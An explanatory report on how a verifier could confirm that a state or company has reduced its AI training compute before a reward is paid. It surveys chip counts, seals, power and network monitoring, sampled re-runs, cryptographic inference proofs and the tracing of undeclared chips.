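# Verifying compliance with AI development limits before rewards are granted

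## What is an AI development limit, and how could a reward depend on it?

An AI development limit is a commitment by a government or company to keep its work on more capable artificial intelligence (AI) within a stated bound. The bound may apply to the size of the models it trains, the number of chips it owns or the research it does. Researchers have drafted several international agreements around such limits, in response to the risk of catastrophe from very capable systems, and these drafts cover in detail how to catch a party that cheats. Much less attention has gone to an arrangement in which a state or company (the recipient) reduces its AI development and receives money or a concession in instalments. The state, fund or other body that provides the reward (the payer) releases each instalment only after a verifier has confirmed the reduction. The verifier could be a rival state, an international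 body or an auditor.

### Why compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) attributes progress in AI to the large-scale use of specialised chips and to improvements in algorithms. Most proposals limit compute, which means both the computing capacity of AI chips and the amount of calculation done with them, because chips are easier to track than algorithms. Chips have to be bought, housed and powered, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. An algorithm can be sent in an email, and nobody can count the people who know it.

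Chips also come from very few places. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international agreements, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips require. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier who wants to know how many new chips are made therefore has few factories to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten think there are few enough that, in the worst case, governments could halt production altogether.

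A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. FLOP/s is a speed, measured in operations per second, and some proposals limit speed as well as, or instead of, the total. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Verifiers can use this unit to add up chips of different makes. Training makes or improves a model, while inference runs a finished one, for instance to answer a customer's question. The same chips can do both, so a verifier can't tell from a chip count alone whether the owner is keeping to a limit on training.

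Some rough arithmetic connects the units. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a developer achieves half of that in practice, a run takes about this long:

| Size of the run | On 16 H100s | On 10,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 2 weeks | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
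| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4,000 years | 6.3 years | 230 days |

Training at lower precision can roughly halve these times.

### Four kinds of limit

The most common proposal is a ceiling on the size of a training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Their ceiling is low enough that two models already public in 2025 exceed it. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Other recent proposals set the ceiling as high as 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times greater.

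Nobody can derive the right limit from first principles. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the scale at which training becomes dangerous is unknown, and they choose a low ceiling because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also note that better algorithms and data make a model of any given size more capable each year, so a fixed ceiling becomes looser over time. The height of the ceiling also affects how much a recipient gives up in exchange for a reward. A recipient that has never trained anything above 10²⁶ FLOP gives up nothing, at least for now, by promising to stay below 10²⁷.

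A cap on chips limits how much hardware an owner may have, rather than how much computation a training run may use. A state might agree to own no more than 500,000 H100-equivalents, for example. Scher and colleagues propose a narrower cap, under which nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility; that many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the table's figures, an owner of 16 unmonitored chips would need about four years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, but only two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes compulsory. The cap therefore helps enforce the prohibition much more than it helps enforce the approval requirement. The great attraction of a cap is that inspectors can check it by counting chips, but the owner can still use the permitted chips for anything the agreement does not separately forbid.

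Under a full halt, the recipient trains nothing for an agreed period. The idea has some political support. US Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November 2026 for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A halt is easy to check if the chips have no other work, because the operator can switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat continuously verified power-off as the fallback wherever other methods leave doubt. But a company with paying customers would want to keep running its finished models, and the verifier would then have to distinguish inference from training on live machines.

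The remaining kind of limit is a cut in the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable, as opposed to serving customers or safety research. A company might agree to reduce that share from 60% to 30%. Scher and colleagues would instead ban particular lines of research by law and rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means, to uncover breaches. Limiting the share leaves the company more freedom, but the company can offset the cut by adding chips. A company with 100,000 chips that devotes 60% of them to capabilities research uses 60,000. If it doubles its fleet and halves the share, it still uses 60,000. The limit therefore needs an absolute figure as well as a percentage, and the verifier needs access to the company's own records, because no one can tell from outside the building how a company divides its compute.

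### Three bargains

Any of these limits can be part of different kinds of bargain. In the most familiar kind, a party that doesn't comply is punished. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and active disruption of projects that head towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). A party that complies isn't paid for it, but it avoids the penalties and benefits from its rivals holding back as well.

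Rewards given on signing may bring in reluctant governments. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could receive security benefits, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, in return for taking part. But a provider that delivers everything at the start has nothing left to withhold when the reductions are due.

Payment after verification reverses that order. Published proposals for AI agreements do not appear to contain a detailed scheme of this kind, so most claims about how it would work are inferences from fields that have tried it, mainly arms control and environmental finance. A simple example with invented figures shows the steps.

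A state declares 100,000 H100-equivalents in four data centres and reports that 40,000 of them are training models. It agrees to switch off 20,000 of the training chips for a year and not to increase training on the others. The payer puts $400 million in escrow, where a third party holds it until the conditions are met. The third party is to release the money in four instalments of $100 million each.

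The declaration comes first and must state precisely which chips it covers, where they are and what they are doing. The verifier checks it before anything changes, because it supplies the baseline, the level of activity from which the reduction will be measured. Then the operator switches off the 20,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts, so the sites' electricity use should fall by about 20 megawatts. Inspectors compare the meter readings with that figure, and count and seal the machines that are switched off. They also examine the 80,000 chips still running, since the recipient could have moved the training there. After three months the verifier issues a certificate, a formal finding that the recipient has met the condition for the first tranche, and the escrow holder pays out $100 million. The next quarter begins with another check. If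 the verifier cannot certify compliance, the money stays in escrow without anyone having to accuse the recipient of wrongdoing.

### From finding violations to proving reductions

A payer who has promised money for a reduction needs positive evidence that the reduction took place. In an ordinary inspection regime, by contrast, inspectors look for violations. If they find none, the inspected party keeps its good standing, even if the inspectors saw little.

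The difference is clear from the tests Koopmanschap and Barten set for a successful regime. No monitored facility may violate the agreement, all new chips above the threshold must enter monitored facilities, and inspectors must find all existing chips above the threshold and bring them in too. These tests are sensible for a prohibition, but if a payer used them to release money, a country that had never trained a large model, and never intended to, could collect the reward without reducing anything.

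Gaps in the evidence also matter more when a reward depends on compliance. Suppose a camera in the recipient's largest hall fails for nine days. If the limit is enforced only by punishing violations, the failure has little effect, because it doesn't prove a violation and few governments would impose penalties over it. But if $100 million depends on the quarter's certificate, the verifier must account for those nine days with other records, such as power meter readings, or refuse to certify.

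A party that faces only punishment can benefit from hiding its activities, but a recipient that needs a certificate to be paid loses money if its compliance can't be checked, so it has a reason to let inspectors in. The temptation to deceive shifts to the start of the process, when the recipient declares how many chips it is using. If the state in the example had 25,000 chips in training but declared 40,000, then 15,000 of the 20,000 chips it switches off could have been idle already, and the payer would get only a quarter of the reduction it paid for.

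Even full cooperation at the declared sites cannot show that no undeclared sites exist. Inspectors can see that 20,000 chips in a known building are idle, but they can only search for other buildings and report that they found none. Any certificate will therefore rest partly on a search that found nothing, and whoever grants the reward has to decide beforehand how thorough that search must be.

### The state of international talks in December 2026

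No binding international limit on AI training existed in early December 2026, with or without rewards. The United States and China have a new forum where they could discuss one. *How to Catch a GPU* and similar studies assume governments are willing to negotiate limits, but these two governments have so far aimed for much less.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country notify the other of serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a channel for communication, not a treaty. The US kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing has pressed for movement on them more consistently than on anything else. Easing them would be an obvious concession to offer in return for a limit. Within a week, the two governments had announced a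 dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' nearly identical official texts, and neither quoted passage contains a limit on training.

The November summit in Shenzhen did not produce one either. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent's aims for the dialogue there were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the incident channel. After the summit he announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.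 In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on computing power that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Britain has a more ambitious plan with a longer timetable. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four proposed safeguards, none of which is a limit on training: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. Trump and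 Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unresolved issues AsiaOne describes are import duties and the tariff truce.

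## How can inspectors check what declared chips are doing?

In the example above, a state switches off 20,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents, keeps another 20,000 training and uses the remaining 60,000 for other work, which for simplicity we can assume is inference. The verifier's certificate has to cover all 100,000. Checking the chips that are off is a familiar problem, because inspectors in other fields have long counted objects, sealed them and returned to check for tampering. Checking running chips is much harder, because an inspector standing beside the rack can't tell inference from training.

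### Counts, seals and cameras

Scher and Thiergart (2024) think governments could begin physical inspections immediately if the host lets inspectors in (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay where they are. A count shows how many chips of each type are present, and inspectors can compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. They can also use seals, which are tags that break visibly if someone opens a server's case or reconnects its power cable. Counts and seals reveal the site's size and layout, which an owner may consider a trade secret, but they don't expose models or data.

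Inspectors discover a broken seal only when they check it, so the interval between visits matters. Suppose the state breaks the seals on its 20,000 idle chips the day after an inspection and the next inspection is a month away. At half of peak speed, the figure used for the table in the previous section, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before anyone noticed, 26 times the ceiling Scher and colleagues propose. With daily inspections, the total falls to about 9 × 10²³, just under the ceiling. This is a good argument for resident inspectors, who live near the site and can enter at any hour. Between their rounds, cameras can show that nobody carried out a server or plugged in a cable. Cameras also record the faces of staff and the arrangement of the hall, so the two sides have to agree on where each camera points.

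A chip could also report its location. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, the chip replies to messages from several servers around the world, and the verifier measures how long each reply takes. A reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from less than 750 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, but an owner who extracts the key can answer from anywhere. Chips would probably need better protection against tampering before a rival state could trust the method.

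### Power, network traffic and bandwidth

Power sensors measure the electricity that a building, a row of racks or a single machine draws. They work best on chips that should be off, because the correct reading is close to zero. If the state restarted 500 of its 20,000 idle chips, they would draw about half a megawatt on circuits that should carry almost no power. In the halls still running, which draw about 80 megawatts, inspectors could mistake the same half megawatt for extra cooling on a warm afternoon.

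Power readings could, in principle, also show what kind of work a machine is doing. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate and then pause together to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step. Power use during inference follows customers' demand. Scher and Thiergart expect it will be difficult to tell these kinds of work apart if a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier. An operator could, for instance, run pointless calculations to smooth out the pattern. Scher and Thiergart think the method might work if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would let them record the power pattern of each kind of declared job.

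A network tap is a device on the cable between chips that copies the data passing through. It provides much more detailed evidence than a power meter. During training, chips constantly send each other gradients, the corrections that each step makes to the model's parameters, whereas a finished model that answers questions mostly needs to send and receive text. But the copied data may include the model itself, so no recipient would let a rival take it away. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore separates capturing the evidence from evaluating it. Small, simple devices capture the traffic and commit to it, and computers with no outside connection then evaluate it. In such an arrangement, the verifier need only learn whether the records passed.

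*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, suggests that engineers could retrofit some taps to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. The paper also lists as unsolved the problem of how a verifier, given all the traffic between a cluster's chips, can establish that the cluster ran *only* the claimed work.

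Limiting the traffic is simpler than interpreting it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections that carry about 100 megabytes a second. A stricter variant uses taps to confirm that the rate stays below 100 kilobytes a second. Even that limit should still leave room for serving text, which takes up very little data. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a month on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. If all of those chips had served text, a rack of 100 would have handled about 6,000 tokens, or 25 kilobytes, a second.

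Training needs far more bandwidth, because a model with 100 billion parameters produces about 200 gigabytes of gradients at each step, if each gradient takes two bytes. If racks shared the work and exchanged all their gradients after every step, each exchange would take half a second over the fast cables, 33 minutes at 100 megabytes a second, and 23 days at 100 kilobytes a second. Developers can compress the gradients or exchange them less often, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in such distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification. They still consider bandwidth limits especially promising, because the limits require only physical access and minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors never have to see any code.

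A bandwidth limit doesn't restrict training inside each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else. If those are H100s, the group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months but would take 500 years to reach 10²⁷. Bandwidth limits therefore suit an agreement with a high ceiling on training compute. Under a low ceiling, the groups would have to be much smaller, or someone would have to monitor the training inside them.

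### Security features on the chip

The chip itself is best placed to record what it calculates. Secure boot stops a chip from running software that lacks an approved signature. Confidential Computing, which Nvidia offers on the H100 and its successors, protects data while the chip processes it and produces a signed statement of which code the chip loaded. With further development, chips could keep logs that a verifier could analyse without seeing the model. Baker and colleagues think such features could ultimately have the smallest margin of error of any method.

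Baker and colleagues also think the security problems are severe. The verifier has to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and a Chinese inspector, for example, has little reason to trust an American design that may contain a back door. They call for open designs that outsiders can examine, and for ways to scan a finished chip and compare it with its blueprint. Even if that works, owners might have to replace chips already in use.

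A compromise is to put a separate secure processor beside an existing chip. Researchers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it may connect to. It would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

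### Re-running samples of declared work

A verifier can ask the recipient to keep a log and then repeat parts of it, rather than watch every calculation. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in memory, and the developer would later produce a training history that accounted for the fingerprints. Scher and Thiergart draw on his proposal for what they call compute accounting. The data centre logs what its chips did, the verifier tests the log, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

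The operator divides the log into short segments, for example one minute of work on an eight-chip machine. For each segment, it stores the inputs, code and outputs, and gives the verifier a hash of the record, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record. The verifier chooses segments at random only after receiving all the hashes. The operator then supplies the records for those segments, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the work and compares the results.

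Inspectors need surprisingly few checks. Suppose 1% of the logged segments are false because the operator was training a forbidden model at the time. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on an accurate segment, so the chance that *n* checks all miss the false ones is 0.99ⁿ. With 300 checks, that chance is about 5%, which leaves about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. The size of the log hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

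| Share of segments that are false | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The share of false entries the verifier must be able to detect depends on the limit. The 80,000 running chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter, and 1% of that is 3 × 10²⁴, three times Scher and colleagues' ceiling. To catch a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier must detect false entries that make up about a third of 1% of the log, which takes about 930 checks for the same 95% chance of detection. At one minute each, a single eight-chip machine could still repeat all the samples in less than a day.

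These figures hold only if a re-run always exposes a false segment. If re-runs exposed only half of them, the verifier would need about twice as many checks. Honest re-runs also don't always match. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a server changes the order depending on how many customers it is serving. The verifier has to control these differences or tolerate them, and a dishonest operator can try to keep the effects of cheating within the tolerance. An operator might also design code and data that pass a partial re-run while doing something else, and Baker and colleagues list tests for this kind of deception among the open problems.

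More importantly, sampling covers only the work in the log. An operator who trains a model without logging it would pass every random check, because the log would contain no false segment to find. The verifier therefore has to know how much work the chips could have done and compare that with the log. Over a quarter, the 80,000 chips have about 173 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours, or seven hours per chip, and ordinary maintenance might easily account for seven unlogged hours in three months. Under a low ceiling, the operator therefore has to explain almost every hour. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would be far easier to verify, since these chips couldn't reach it in a quarter even if they did nothing else.

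The mathematics doesn't determine how much certainty is enough. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that required intrusive inspection.

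### Why independent layers matter

Each of these methods has a gap, so Baker and colleagues recommend combining them. They describe six "layers", each of which could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. One is the chip's security features. Two more are devices outside the chip: network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters, whose readings show whether the declared and re-run work adds up to the expected total. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies.

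The personnel layers, such as interviews and whistleblowing, need the least preparation because they require no new technology. They can reveal an unlogged training run that no sampling scheme would find, but their effectiveness is uncertain. If only 20 loyal people know about the run, perhaps none will report it, and a skilled liar may deceive an interviewer.

The value of using several layers of verification depends on whether they fail separately. Suppose a cheat has a one-in-five chance of getting past each of three layers. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting past all three is 0.2³, or less than 1%. But if the same trick defeats all of them, the chance is still one in five, and the extra layers add expense without adding protection. Baker and colleagues call their six layers only "largely independent". Taps and analog sensors, for instance, both rely on a trusted computer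 cluster to analyse what they collect. If they shared a cluster, an operator who compromised it could weaken both layers, though this would not affect whistleblowers.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on what both sides can examine and trust. It considers narrow-purpose hardware, which does one verification task, and a data centre that the parties verify jointly. Narrow-purpose hardware is attractive because a suspicious engineer can take it apart and understand it, which nobody can do with a modern AI chip. In the jointly verified data centre, both sides examine the building and its equipment before any sensitive work goes in. The parties could use this data centre for the re-runs that the sampling scheme requires.

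The approaches fit together fairly well, since two of the layers need trusted clusters anyway, but they require different political commitments. A state can try out a small device without much risk, whereas a shared data centre requires rivals to agree on its location, guards and suppliers, and then send some of their most valuable secrets there. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

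Scher and colleagues' agreement also covers the case where none of these methods work. *Article VII*, the chip-verification clause of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets the treaty's inspection agency restrict the bandwidth between chips to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. If the agency decides that current methods can't provide enough assurance, the owner must turn the chips off, and inspectors or other approved means must continually confirm that they stay off. The owner therefore bears the loss when verification technology is immature. This makes sense for a prohibition meant to prevent catastrophe, but a recipient who volunteers for a paid reduction will want to know before signing how often it might have to turn its chips off.

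### FlashProve and cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof can replace the trusted re-run. The operator supplies a file that anyone can check mathematically without seeing the model or repeating the work. Until recently, such proofs worked only for fairly small models. One earlier system, zkLLM, reached 13 billion parameters, according to *Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing method.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that its Frontier Red Team built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider commits to a model by publishing a mathematical fingerprint of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After the model answers a request, FlashProve generates a proof that the committed weights produced the answer. The customer or inspector checks the proof against the fingerprint. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it reveals nothing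 about the weights.

The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, of which roughly 17 billion are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
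| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Speed of the prover on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Extra computing per GPU, compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

The provider can't prove every answer, because at an overhead of 70 to 95 times, 60,000 serving chips would need millions more to produce the proofs. But the sampling argument applies here too. Proving one request in a thousand would add between 7% and 10% to the provider's computing. A verifier who wanted 930 proofs a quarter would receive about 17 gigabytes of files and could check them in four and a half hours. The provider must record its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will choose, or it could run the approved model only for those.

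It is harder to match the proof to the output of an ordinary commercial service. FlashProve uses a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, so every run gives exactly the same result, whereas commercial services use floating-point arithmetic and rounding. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from conventional inference matched the whole-number model's first choice of token at every position. A looser test accepts small deviations, but passing it doesn't establish how the text was produced. A recipient would have to either serve its customers with the whole-number version or persuade the verifier to accept the looser test.

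*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, claims to have closed this gap with proofs that work on ordinary serving software. Its most complete demonstration, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time, and part of its zero-knowledge argument remains open. *Sable*'s proofs reveal parts of the calculation and would leak a private model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

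PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that proofs of this kind could "contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". They wouldn't be enough on their own, because a valid proof shows only that a particular model gives a particular output. It doesn't show which chip did the calculation, when, or what else the chip did that day. A state could serve all its customers from 30,000 chips, declare that the work occupied 60,000, and train a new model on the other 30,000, and every proof would still be valid. The verifier would need the chip-hour accounts to catch this.

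A proof also doesn't show how the model was made or how much computing that took. It covers only the tokens selected for checking, and the main benchmark checked one generated token per request. Ticong adds that the fingerprint has to come from someone the checker trusts, since a provider could otherwise commit to the wrong model from the start. The team used a system called Lean to prove properties of the protocol, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The project's GitHub page describes it as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has not announced any plan to use it in its commercial services.

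### Verifying inference only, or training as well

FlashProve belongs to a family of methods called inference-only verification. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI development*, defines these as methods meant to establish that the monitored chips are used only to run permitted models. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of FLOP. The AI 2040 plan recommends developing inference-only verification before training verification, and Lui sees growing interest in that order among people who work on the subject. She thinks inference-only work has some use, but she warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it.

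If the agreement is a halt, there is a strong case for verifying inference first. The verifier can keep a list of permitted models, all finished and each with a fixed fingerprint, and treat any other large computation as a violation. Operators can also slow the connections between racks, because genuine inference doesn't need fast ones. Training is much harder to verify because the model changes at every step, thousands of chips depend on one another's results, and the code and data are among the developer's most closely guarded secrets. The verifier also has to know where each run began. Otherwise a developer could train a model up to the ceiling, declare the result a new starting point, and train it up to the ceiling again.

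Inference-only verification is not enough under a partial limit, though. If an agreement allows training runs up to 10²⁶ FLOP, a verifier who can recognise only inference can't tell permitted training from forbidden training. A recipient may also want to fix a security flaw in a model already in service, which usually requires a little more training. If the only working tools verify inference, negotiators may have to choose between a total halt and no agreement, even if the payer could afford to reward a 20% reduction.

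Finished models can also contribute to progress by writing code for experiments and producing text that later models learn from. A perfect inference-only system would still allow this, so it would verify that training had stopped but not that capabilities research had.

Some partial limits don't require training verification if the parties define them by number of chips. In the example, the verifier could place the 60,000 inference chips behind slow connections, confirm that the 20,000 switched-off chips stay off, and leave the other 20,000 free to train anything. Their hardware limits those last chips to about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a quarter at half of peak speed, so the verifier would know the maximum amount of training without inspecting any of it. This caps total training rather than the size of a single run, so it would suit a payer who wants less training overall but not one who wants to prevent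 any model above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also works only if the groups of chips stay separated.

### What could support a certificate today

In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira that no technology exists today to confirm confidently that China had stopped. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, takes much the same view in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. The survey says that a pause in training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres turn back on. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run, and found plausible answers to every implementation problem they identified. But they expect that operators will probably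 be able to get round the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress.

For the four claims that a payer might want certified in the example, the position in December 2026 looks roughly like this:

| Claim in the certificate | Evidence | Could it support a payment now? |
|---|---|---|
| The 20,000 listed chips stayed off | Seals, daily rounds, cameras, power meters | Yes |
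| The 60,000 inference chips could not join a large training run | Slow connections, with inspectors to check the cables | Probably, after a trial, if the ceiling is high |
| The 60,000 inference chips ran only permitted models | Taps, re-runs, cryptographic proofs | No |
| No training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP | Complete logs, re-runs, accounts of almost every chip-hour | No |

All four claims concern only declared sites. The first is by far the strongest, because the methods for checking it are old and cheap. If a payer insists on either of the last two today, the only dependable substitute is to shut down the chips concerned. For the third claim, that would take 60,000 chips away from paying customers, and the recipient would presumably want far more than $100 million a quarter in return.

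## How can undeclared chips and data centres be found?

Even a perfect check of the state's 100,000 declared chips would not reveal its total activity. The state could be running another 30,000 in an undeclared building, and its total training might even have risen. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a cheater can evade almost any limit on AI development by moving the forbidden work to compute that nobody monitors effectively. Stricter monitoring of declared sites makes a hidden one more attractive. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem, for instance with North Korea's undeclared uranium enrichment.

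To get closer to a complete count, a verifier can track every chip from the factory to the server rack and investigate any that are missing, which limits the total number a state could be hiding. It can also search for buildings that might contain chips, which limits how many could be hidden in one place.

### Accounting for chips

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips. In 2024, more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, so inspecting every large data centre would mean visiting many with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 plants fabricated the advanced chips.

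For new chips, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central register of powerful AI chips. Manufacturers would enter each chip when they made it, and the register would record its owner, location, declared purpose and every transfer. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the verifier track each chip through testing and packaging until it reaches a monitored facility, and that production stop at any plant that cannot be tracked. They think a plant for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds random inspections of factories and chip owners. Inspectors would check that no production line is making unregistered chips and that owners of older chips still have them.

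*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits of such a register would probably be enough, because a data centre for frontier training needs so many chips. The arithmetic supports this for large diversions. If 100,000 of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips had left their registered locations, auditors would have to check about 600 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would have to check about 6,000 if 10,000 chips were missing, and about 60,000 if 1,000 were. But a missing chip may only reflect poor record-keeping, and these audits can't find chips that were never registered.

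Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. They expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the variety of sales channels makes chips difficult to trace. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia, others with server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others with one of the many small resellers that a few large distributors supply. Auditors could trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records. But sellers can forge documents and buyers can hide behind other companies, so Avellar and Grunewald expect paper checks alone to work only against cheats of low to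 moderate sophistication.

Visits are more reliable, although a US indictment from 2026 shows how they can fail. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to replace the missing servers during an inspection. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Inspectors should therefore check that the equipment works, in addition to reading its serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking buyers to return particular chips at short notice, which a buyer who has secretly sold them can't do.

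Nobody knows how many chips have already been smuggled without being detected. Epoch AI, a research institute that has studied smuggling to China, is unsure of both that number and how many of the missing chips ended up there.

### How many chips researchers have traced

Koopmanschap and Barten use public figures from Epoch AI, which already trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. They think further work could identify many of these owners too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

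A million chips is ten times the declared fleet of the state in the example, so this bound would not help the payer much. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million, although it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. A verifier with access to company records should do much better, but its count would need to be very accurate, because a 1% error in a count of 1.12 million chips is 11,200 chips, enough to fill a large data centre.

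### Searching by satellite and electricity use

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that most sites of at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, can be detected if their owners aren't trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

The main clue in a satellite image is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the combination looks odd. Smaller sites look more and more like ordinary businesses:

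| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Who else uses this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and several hundred or more data centres |
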